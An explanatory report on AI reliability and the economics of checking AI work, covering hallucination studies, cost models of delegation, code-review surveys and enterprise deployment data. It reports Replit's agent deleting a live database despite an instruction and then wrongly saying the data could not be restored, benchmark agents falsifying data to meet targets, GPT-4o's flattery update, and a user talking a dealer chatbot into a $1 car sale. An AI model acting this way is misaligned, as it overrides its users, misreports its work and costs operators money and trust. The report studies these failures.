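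These rates are high partly because the questions were deliberately hard and even a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The models also date from late 2025. On research questions, Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong or non-existent source for only 7.0% of its claims, but the cited source didn't support 29.5% of them. A reader who checks only that each source exists would therefore miss most of the errors. Web search didn't always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

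This failure is easier to count in programming. Code often relies on packages, ready-made components that a program downloads from a public registry, and models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked every package name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In an earlier study that used the same prompts on 2024's models, the rate was 3.59% for the best model and averaged 5.2% for commercial models, so it has hardly changed. Churilov ran one of the five models at minimal reasoning effort and two others without extended reasoning, so the rates might be lower at stronger settings.

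An invented package usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several AI companies. Such attacks seem rare so far, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, though at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

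### What false answers have cost

The case businesses cite most often is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow discounts after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told customers. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

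Better product design would have prevented this. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so the airline already had the text the chatbot should have quoted. The tribunal saw no reason why the customer should check one part of the company's website against another. The ruling is weaker evidence about current AI than its fame suggests, because the conversation took place in November 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision doesn't establish that the chatbot used a large language model. The ruling's lasting effect is on liability, since a company cannot assume that customers will bear the cost of its chatbot's errors.

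Invented citations have cost professional firms more. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 after they filed a brief in which about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong, including at least two to cases that did not exist. Later that year, Deloitte's Australian firm repaid the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 because its report for a government department cited non-existent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed using an OpenAI model for part of the work.

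In both cases the firm was selling its own expertise, and an ordinary check would have caught the inventions. Looking up 27 citations takes a junior lawyer a few hours at most. Software can automate that check, but the *HalluHard* results show that someone still has to read the sources to see whether they support the argument. Better training would help with both problems, but no current model is reliable enough for a lawyer to skip the reading.

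### Unpredictable behaviour

A model's answers can vary from run to run even at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

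The cause is that servers process requests from many customers in batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the server's chips add numbers, which affects rounding. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. This is harmless in a biography, but in an agent it can lead to a different database query, which affects every later step.

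Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, their method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard one. Developers can therefore sell repeatability if they use more computing power. But a repeatable model can still give the same wrong answer every time, and customers rarely type exactly the same words twice.

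Differences in wording matter because a model responds to the exact text it receives, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will treat two versions of the same request the same way. In the Princeton tests, several recent models still lost accuracy when a user rephrased a question. Dong and colleagues found larger effects in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025). They took a standard test on which leading models score close to the maximum and wrote variants of each prompt with slightly different phrasing, context or requirements. Across 46 models, performance fell by as much as 61.8% when a model had to succeed on all the variants. The drop also reflects small changes to the task in some variants and the extra difficulty of passing several tests instead of one.

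Upgrades can also cause failures. A business writes its prompts and software around the behaviour of one version of a model, and a better version may behave differently in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person would hardly have noticed them, but a program that ran the answer directly would have failed.

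A business can protect itself by staying on a fixed version of the model and running its own tests before it switches. The customer has to build this protection into its own product, and it lasts only until the developer retires the old version.

It also doesn't protect against faults at the developer. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of work. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one request misrouted. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly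 while others noticed nothing. Anthropic admitted that its standard tests had not caught the problem.

The losses from such a fault are hard to trace. Nobody sues over it, and most of the loss is time that programmers spend looking for errors in their own work. Anthropic needed better monitoring of its servers, and better model training would have made no difference. Customers could have limited the damage only by checking the output, an expense they had hoped to avoid.

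### Poor instruction following

Companies usually give a customer-service agent a long list of rules about refunds, identity checks, tone and forbidden subjects. Errors compound over these rules as they do over the steps of a long task. A model that follows each of 50 independent rules in 99% of conversations follows all 50 in only 61% of them.

In practice, models also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) by asking models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. Including a word is a very simple instruction, and no real agent has 500 of them, so the test is more useful for showing how performance declines than for predicting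 any particular failure. Newer models probably do better. Product design can also help. For example, ordinary software can enforce a refund limit every time, so the company need not rely on the model to remember it.

Instructions can also conflict. The company that deploys a model, called the operator, writes rules in a system prompt, and the user then types requests. Developers intend the operator's rules to take priority, but the model receives both as one sequence of text and prioritizes the operator's rules only to the extent that it was trained to. *IHEval* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with 3,538 examples, some of which contained conflicting instructions. Every model tested did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

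In December 2023, a visitor told a California Chevrolet dealer's ChatGPT-based chatbot to agree with everything he wrote, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a large new car. The dealer did not sell him the car, so it suffered only embarrassment. Training the model to give the operator firmer priority over users would have helped, as would keeping the chatbot from discussing prices.

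The most serious failures happen when an agent does something that nobody authorised. The best-documented case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and it worked.

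The lasting loss was therefore small. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Both safeguards are long-standing practice in software engineering, and separating the databases would alone have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent tried to do. Lemkin could not have prevented it by checking the agent's commands, because the command ran before he saw it.

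Many companies have drawn the same conclusion about permissions. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by people who build agents. Speakers described starting with simple tasks and extending an agent's autonomy gradually, partly because hallucinations and errors had damaged users' confidence. This gradual approach limits both the harm agents can do and the amount of work a company gives them.

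Restrictions on access can't cover every case, because an agent often needs the access it could misuse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs of this kind. Each job set a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking a rule, for instance by falsifying data. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the 12 models were between 30% and 50%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the scenarios were built to tempt the agents. The spread is more informative, because the 1.3% shows that a capable model need not behave this way.

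### Which of these are alignment failures?

A failure is an alignment failure if the model could have done what its developer and user intended, but its training led it to do something else. By that test, the rounding differences, Anthropic's server bugs and the formatting change in GPT-4 were not alignment failures. The formatting change broke customers' software but did not make the model's aims worse.

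Some failures come from upgrades. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. This had unintentionally trained the model to win approval.

Hallucination can come from a lack of knowledge, as when a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, or from a problem closer to misalignment, as when it answers despite weak evidence. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that a guess about something real has some chance of being right, so guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary scoring. If so, part of the problem is that developers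 have trained models for test scores when customers wanted honest answers. The rest is poor self-assessment, since models guessed too often even when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

A model that overlooks the fortieth rule on a long list has probably reached a limit of its capability, whereas one that breaks a rule it can state correctly is misaligned. Li and colleagues found some cases of misalignment. When they asked models separately about the agents' actions, the models often judged those actions to be wrong. Replit's agent is harder to classify because it may have either lost track of Lemkin's instruction or overridden it. Its own later explanation is poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any reliable record of what caused it.

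## When does it pay to hand work to a system that sometimes fails?

Whether a business should use a model depends on how much its errors cost as well as how often it fails. If someone can spot and fix the errors cheaply, a model that fails one time in five can still save money. But expensive missed errors can make a model lose money even if it fails only one time in fifty. With simple arithmetic, we can work out how accurate a model has to be in each case and how much more a buyer would pay for one that fails less often.

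### A cost model of delegation

The calculation uses six quantities, with illustrative values:

- H is the cost of having a person do the task, here $60.
- a is the price of one model run, here $2.
- p is the probability that the run succeeds.
- k is the cost of having a person check the result, here $15.
- d is the share of errors that the check catches, here 90%. A person then redoes those tasks.
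- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, here $1,000.

If the model works unchecked, the expected cost is a + (1 − p)L, which is 2 + 1,000(1 − p). If a person checks every result, the expected cost is a + k + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]. The bracketed term is the average cost of an error under review. Nine errors in ten cost $60 to redo and the tenth costs $1,000, so the average is $54 + $100 = $154. The expected cost of checked work is therefore 17 + 154(1 − p).

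| Accuracy | Checked | Unchecked | Cheapest option | Most a buyer would pay per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $63 | $302 | Person, $60 | $0 |
| 80% | $48 | $202 | Checked model | $14 |
| 90% | $32 | $102 | Checked model | $30 |
| 95% | $25 | $52 | Checked model | $37 |
| 98% | $20 | $22 | Checked model | $42 |
| 99% | $19 | $12 | Unchecked model | $50 |
| 99.9% | $17 | $3 | Unchecked model | $59 |

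Having the model do the task and checking its work costs less than having a person do it when the model's error rate is below (H − a − k)/[dH + (1 − d)L], which is 43/154, or 28%. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below k/[d(L − H)], which is 15/846, or 1.8%. So a person should do the task if the model is less than 72% accurate, the model should do it under review if its accuracy is between 72% and about 98%, and it can work unchecked above that.

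The maximum in the last column is what remains of the $60 after the buyer has paid for checks, rework and missed errors. When a reviewer checks the work, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises this maximum by $1.54, because the reviewer already prevents most of the damage. Without review, each extra point raises it by $10. Greater reliability is therefore worth most to buyers who have stopped checking the work or are about to stop.

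Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% on a task the model can already do adds about $36 to what this buyer would pay per run, while a new task that the model gets right 80% of the time adds only $14. For this buyer, the comparison favours work on reliability over new skills, but it leaves out how many new tasks a developer could add and how much the research for each improvement would cost. Competition also keeps prices well below what buyers would pay, so these figures are upper limits on revenue.

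Failures also cost less when they are predictable. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks out of ten, and the average cost is $13.60 per task, including a person's work on the other two. The erratic agent is equally accurate, but every result needs checking, which raises the average to $47.80. A company would pay up to $480 for the steady agent's eight tasks and only $142 for the erratic agent's ten.

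### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds depend heavily on the loss from a missed error and the cost of a check.

| Loss from a missed error (L) | Cost of a check (k) | Model works under review | Model works unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $15 | 33% to 58% | above 58% |
| $1,000 | $5 | 66% to 99.4% | above 99.4% |
| $1,000 | $15 | 72% to 98.2% | above 98.2% |
| $1,000 | $40 | 88% to 95.3% | above 95.3% |
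| $1,000 | $50 | never | above 94.2% |
| $10,000 | $15 | 96% to 99.8% | above 99.8% |

A mediocre model can work alone when mistakes cost little, but when each mistake costs $10,000, even a model that is right 95% of the time isn't worth using with a reviewer checking its work, because the reviewer misses one error in ten.

Cheaper checks can substitute for a more reliable model. At 90% accuracy, cutting the cost of a check from $15 to $5 raises what the buyer would pay by $10, as much as 6.5 points of accuracy would. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the limit on growth is people's capacity to verify AI's work. It notes that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. This fits the arithmetic, but it also suggests that the main limit may be the difficulty of checking work rather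 than unreliability, since a developer could earn more by making its model's work easier to check without making the model more accurate.

The calculation makes several simplifications, and some of them matter a great deal:

- **People make mistakes too.** If the person gets the task wrong 2% of the time and nobody notices, human work really costs $80, and the model is worth using under review from 63% accuracy instead of 72%.
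- **People differ in speed.** For an expert who can do the task for $30, the model must be 90% accurate before it saves anything.
- **Losses vary.** If one missed error in a thousand costs $1 million, that alone adds $1,000 to the average loss.
- **The buyer has to discover p.** To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.8%, a company would need to see about 170 successes in a row. With a $10,000 loss it would need about 1,800, and a new version of the model might oblige it to start again.

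The formula also assumes that the company checks either every result or none. With useful confidence scores, it could check only the doubtful ones. If a model is 95% accurate and the 10% of answers with the lowest scores contain four-fifths of its errors, checking only those answers brings the cost per task to about $20, compared with $25 for checking everything. But if the scores are no better than chance at identifying errors, as was nearly the case for many models in the Princeton airline tests, checking the same share brings the cost per task to $49. Scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones can therefore save a buyer money even when accuracy stays the same.

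Another assumption is that whoever decides about checking also bears the loss, but in a company these are often different people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result, while the employer cares about the outcome. The paper proves that the worker's best choice jumps between doing the task, delegating with checks and delegating without them, so a slight change in the worker's or the AI's ability can lead the worker to stop checking.

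A more accurate model can leave a company worse off, even when everyone acts rationally. Suppose that in the example above the worker bears only $200 of the $1,000 loss. The worker will then stop checking once the model reaches 88% accuracy, although the employer would want checks up to 98%. At 85% accuracy, the worker still checks and the task costs the company $40. If the developer improves the model to 90%, the worker stops checking and the cost rises to $102. Huang and colleagues derive the same kind of result in general form, but they haven't measured how often it happens.

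The same gap can exist between a company and its customers. Catalini and colleagues model a firm that spends on verification until another dollar would save less than a dollar of liability. If others bear most of the losses, the firm checks little and deploys more. In the table, reducing the firm's share of the loss from $1,000 to $100 lets it use a model with 58% accuracy without checking the output. Weak liability could increase sales of unreliable models for a while, whereas rulings like the one against Air Canada make buyers care more about reliability.

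### Work in which one mistake spoils the rest

So far, this section has treated each task separately. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modeled products that need many tasks to go right. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and the failure of one, an O-ring, destroyed it. In the model, a worker's quality, q, is the average share of its maximum value that a product keeps after the worker performs a task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Leaving capital aside, expected output is nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly.

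Because the workers' qualities multiply, each worker's care is worth more when the others are careful. Take a product with ten tasks that is worth $1,000 if all ten go well. If the other nine workers have a quality of 99%, raising the tenth from 90% to 99% adds $82 to the expected value. If the other nine are at 90%, the same improvement adds only $35. Careful workers therefore end up together in the same firms, and small differences in skill produce large differences in pay. Workers in a ten-task firm where everyone is at 99% would earn about 51% more than workers in one where everyone is at 95%.

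Applied to AI, the model implies that the most careful firms stand to gain or lose the most, depending on how reliable the agent is. If the firm with nine workers at 99% replaces its tenth, also at 99%, with an agent at 90%, it loses $82 per product. Even a free agent is therefore worth using only if the worker's pay for that task exceeds $82. Where the pay is lower, no price cut can make the agent worth using, so unreliability limits revenue in a way that cost does not.

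Kremer's model is less discouraging for AI for two reasons. First, it assumes that a firm can't replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. That is reasonable for chefs and quarterbacks but less so for software, where a company can run a cheap model several times and keep an attempt that passes a test. Second, Kremer considers production in stages, where later mistakes destroy more valuable work, so the best workers take the later stages. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt did the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a firm would start by giving agents early drafts and keep the final stages for people.

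In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. So the value of automating one task depends on which others the firm has automated. Even if machines improve smoothly, a firm may automate nothing for a while and then several tasks at once. Workers' income can also rise when only some tasks are automated, because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

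*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the time spent checking AI output. In its model, a firm can give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final output. If the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the whole chain succeeds with probability q₁ × … × qₙ. The worker repeats the chain until it succeeds, so if each check takes time t, the expected checking time is t divided by that product.

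Checking several steps together can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considered each step separately, it would give only the third to AI, and the work would take 35.4 units in total. But a single check on all three steps takes 4 units per attempt. AI gets all three right in 25.7% of attempts, so the expected time is 4/0.257, or 15.6 units. The firm should therefore give AI all three steps, even though it usually gets the second one wrong.

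Chains also show why reliability can matter far more in long jobs than in short ones. If every step has the same reliability, q, the chain length that minimises checking time per step is about 1/(1 − q). Raising q from 90% to 99% lengthens the best chain from about ten steps to about 100, and cuts checking time per step by a factor of about ten. Under this model, that improvement is worth little to a firm that checks every step anyway, but a great deal to one that can reorganise its work around longer chains.

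These results generously assume that the check always detects a failure, takes the same time however long the chain is, and lets the firm discard a failed attempt at no cost. The last assumption may hold for a bad draft, but not for a refund that an agent has already paid. A report that took 100 steps to produce is also usually harder to check than one that took ten. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains could cost more to check, and say chaining would still pay if each added step raised the checking cost by less than the step would cost on its own.

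Their evidence from actual use fits the theory. They combined data on the tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude with lists of the steps in business processes and occupations. The steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Among workflows with the same share of steps AI could do, those with these steps scattered used AI for fewer of them. A language model supplied some of the step orders, but the results held up with other orderings. So AI may sell poorly for some work because the suitable steps are far apart, not only because it does them badly.

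### How much time checking takes

People regard checking AI output as a burden. Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its output. These concerns don't show how much time checking takes, however, and the best measurements of time come almost entirely from software.

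In the best-known trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether each task could be done with AI tools from early 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to the technology writer Dubach (2026). The trial measured total time, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from checking. Under the cost model, one possible reason for the result is that these developers knew their code well and could do the work quickly without help.

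The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *2026 02 24 uplift update*, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

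METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is itself evidence that they found it valuable, even though they still had to supervise it.

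Respondents to a METR survey published in May 2026 thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated their speed in the first trial.

Data on code review show more directly how much time checking takes. Programmers who want to change a shared program submit a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes in. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or roughly 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week.

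The survey doesn't say how many hours they spent before AI, but it asked what had changed:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes too large to review easily | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors unable to explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
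| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Most of these answers suggest that k has risen, or that d has fallen because reviewers are rushing. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the problem but broke the way nearly everyone views their email, which the team noticed only after accepting the change. Another said that reviewers used to review code lightly when it came from colleagues whose code normally worked, but now had to examine every change as if an intern had written it. In effect, reviewers can no longer use the author's record to predict which changes need attention, so the company pays for checks it used to skip.

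Only 9% of the people invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and all the figures are self-reported. The problems come as much from the volume of changes as from errors. If AI lets programmers write twice as many changes, reviewers will have more to do even if every change is perfect. Newman and colleagues found no significant change in how often code lacked adequate testing or broke the team's conventions, but they found that descriptions of changes had improved.

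In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most would not reject a code change merely because AI had written it, but they wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. Without these, the reviewer has to reconstruct what the author should have supplied. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

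Reviewers also spend their time differently on AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they took, with 1 taking the most. Running or trying out the code moved from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback moved down the list. Reviewers apparently trust the look of the code less and want to see it work. The ranks are relative, so they don't show whether total review time increased.

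Records from public code repositories seem to contradict this picture, but the time a change takes to merge doesn't measure the reviewer's work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were merged faster than people's in every month studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports only negligible differences in the time to acceptance and the number of comments. A fast merge may mean that nobody looked at the change. In a selected set of projects analysed in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of accepted agent changes were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, but most of that time may have been spent waiting.

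Developers' choices about what to leave unreviewed follow the cost model fairly closely. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their code reorganisations and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share varied only between 8% and 14%. Developers seem to skip checks where a mistake would do little harm. This saves money, but it also makes average review times understate how long careful checking takes.

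### Can AI do the checking?

If another AI model could check the work for $1 instead of $15, the review threshold would fall and the buyer would keep most of the saving. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can for this reason create false confidence, though their argument is theoretical.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same errors. The researchers asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges with 92% accuracy would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases, but the models erred together in about 5% of cases, 7.7 times as often.

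That ratio greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. When one of these judges is wrong, the other is also wrong about 62% of the time, so the second judge would catch only 38% of the first judge's errors instead of 92%. The table applies these rates to the cost model, assuming that an AI check costs $1 and that a person redoes any work the checker rejects, including good work.

| Checker | Errors caught | Good work rejected | Cost at 90% accuracy | Cost at 99% accuracy |
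|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $102 | $12 |
| Person | 90% | 0% | $32 | $19 |
| AI with independent errors | 92% | 8% | $21 | $9 |
| AI with shared errors | 38% | 3% | $69 | $11 |

If the AI checker's errors were independent of those made by the model it checks, it would easily beat a human reviewer. If the two shared errors to the degree Hossain and colleagues measured, using the checker at 90% accuracy would cost more than paying a person $60 to do the task. At 99%, it would still save about a dollar compared with no check. These figures are only illustrative, because the study compared judges with each other on a test of preferences, and a model that checks another's finished work may share more or fewer of its errors.

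Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. A group of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provides about as much information as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. The study's main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4.

Choosing a checker from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, and that accurate models share more errors than weak ones. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models from Google. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found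 that language models and models built specifically for judging tended to be wrong in the same places.

Weaker models share far fewer errors with the leading ones, but they make too many of their own. The correlation between the errors of a leading judge and those of a smaller open-weight judge was only 0.07. By the same arithmetic, a small judge with 66% accuracy would catch about 55% of a leading judge's errors but also reject a third of the leading judge's correct decisions. In the cost model, the total cost at 90% accuracy would again be about $69.

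Experience at work is also mixed. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and large majorities of users said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, probably because people with more reviews to do are more likely to seek help. AI comments also need checking, and 89% of respondents said they checked whether the comments were valid when they appeared on a change.

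AI checkers are more promising where they can use evidence that the first model didn't have. A checker that runs the code, looks up a price in a database or opens a cited source is less likely to repeat the original mistake, because it doesn't rely only on its own judgement. When a company replaces a $15 human review with such checks, some of the money it spent on oversight becomes revenue for an AI developer, even if the model that did the original work is no more reliable.

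## Why do enterprise deployments stall?

Companies that run agents mostly give them short, supervised jobs, as the cost model predicts for systems that still make expensive mistakes. Many other projects are never deployed, and the reasons are less clear. Managers blame poor data, small budgets, vague goals, security and governance as well as unreliable models, and several of these complaints may describe the same problem.

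### How companies use the agents they deploy

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of agents in real use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results concern the 86 surveyed systems that had reached live use or a pilot.

Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 74% of cases, people judge whether the output is right. All questions were optional, so the step figures come from 60 answers and the 74% from 31. Most of the interviewed teams also fix the order of the work in advance. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each step by itself but cannot change the sequence.

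Teams also limit what an agent can damage. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. An agent that diagnoses outages, for example, writes a report and proposes a fix, which an engineer then carries out. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, and interviewees said they often start with employees because mistakes are less serious and experts are close by.

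When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, agents in the larger sample took more steps without help. Builders can evidently make agents that attempt longer jobs, but they give them shorter jobs in live use. We would expect this if reliability were the limit, although the prototypes are different systems and companies also shorten tasks to save time and money.

The study's most quoted result is weaker evidence. Asked to rank five kinds of challenge, 38% of respondents put "core technical performance" first. Only 29 people answered, so the 38% is 11 people, and the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. The category also covers robustness, scalability, response speed and the use of computing resources, not just reliability.

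Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. The other two categories, one for data and models and one for integration and testing, made up about 41%. Combined, they would have ranked slightly ahead of technical performance. But testing an agent's behaviour and protecting it from manipulation are also partly about reliability, so a different grouping could have put reliability further ahead.

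The interviews are more informative. At least seven teams lacked adequate tests and relied on experts to review their agents' output. At least five found that agents made more errors as tasks became more complex, and at least five had to limit an agent because of old systems with their own security and compliance rules. Price mattered less, and teams called the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of the experts it helped.

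All of this describes projects that survived. The 86 systems don't include projects that a company's lawyers blocked or that a company abandoned because its agent failed too often, so the bias could go either way. Pan and colleagues also recruited through their own networks and events for agent developers, and engineers tend to notice engineering problems. Their study provides good evidence about what limits an agent once a company has built it, but little about why other companies never built one.

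### What the "95% fail" figure counted

The claim that 95% of corporate AI projects fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Challapally and colleagues for Project NANDA, which began at MIT. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects.

The 5% that succeeded are a share of all organisations, not of all projects. For AI tools built or adapted for a particular task, the report gives these figures:

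| Stage | Share of organisations | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated such a tool | 60% | 40 points |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 40 points |
| Put it into successful use | 5% | 15 points |

Only 15 of the 95 percentage points represent organisations whose pilots failed. The other 80 represent organisations that never looked into such a tool or never tried one. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is unremarkable for new business software.

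To count as a success, a tool also had to have a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, in the opinion of users or executives. A tool that worked would count as a failure if nobody had noticed its benefit. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them.

Challapally and colleagues mainly blamed tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, which this report counts as a missing capability. Their study is therefore weak evidence that unreliability stops most projects, though people often cite it for that claim.

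### Who pays for the surveys

Many of the later surveys come from companies that sell a remedy. Fivetran, which sells software that moves data between systems, found in its survey that poor data readiness was the leading obstacle, according to Digitalisation World's *Nearly half of enterprises report failed AI projects*. Cloudera, which sells data platforms, commissioned a poll of 1,500 IT leaders. The Datatech Times' *Cloudera survey* (2026) reports that 89% of enterprises had redesigned AI projects because of cost, and also lists rules on where data may be kept as a cause.

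These companies may well be right about their customers' problems. But whoever pays for a survey usually chooses the questions and the possible answers, and the answers offered can greatly affect the results. In *Taking no seriously*, Inflection AI asked 101 people why they had not used a chatbot. Most said, in their own words, that they had no use for one. Moments later, the same people endorsed many reasons from a list of 25. Managers who tick boxes about "data readiness" or "governance" may also be endorsing reasons they would not have given unprompted.

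The phrase "biggest barrier" can also mislead. *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier* (Hale, 2026) describes a survey in which budget was the top obstacle to expanding AI, yet most bosses said more money alone was not the answer. If they are right, budget is not the binding constraint.

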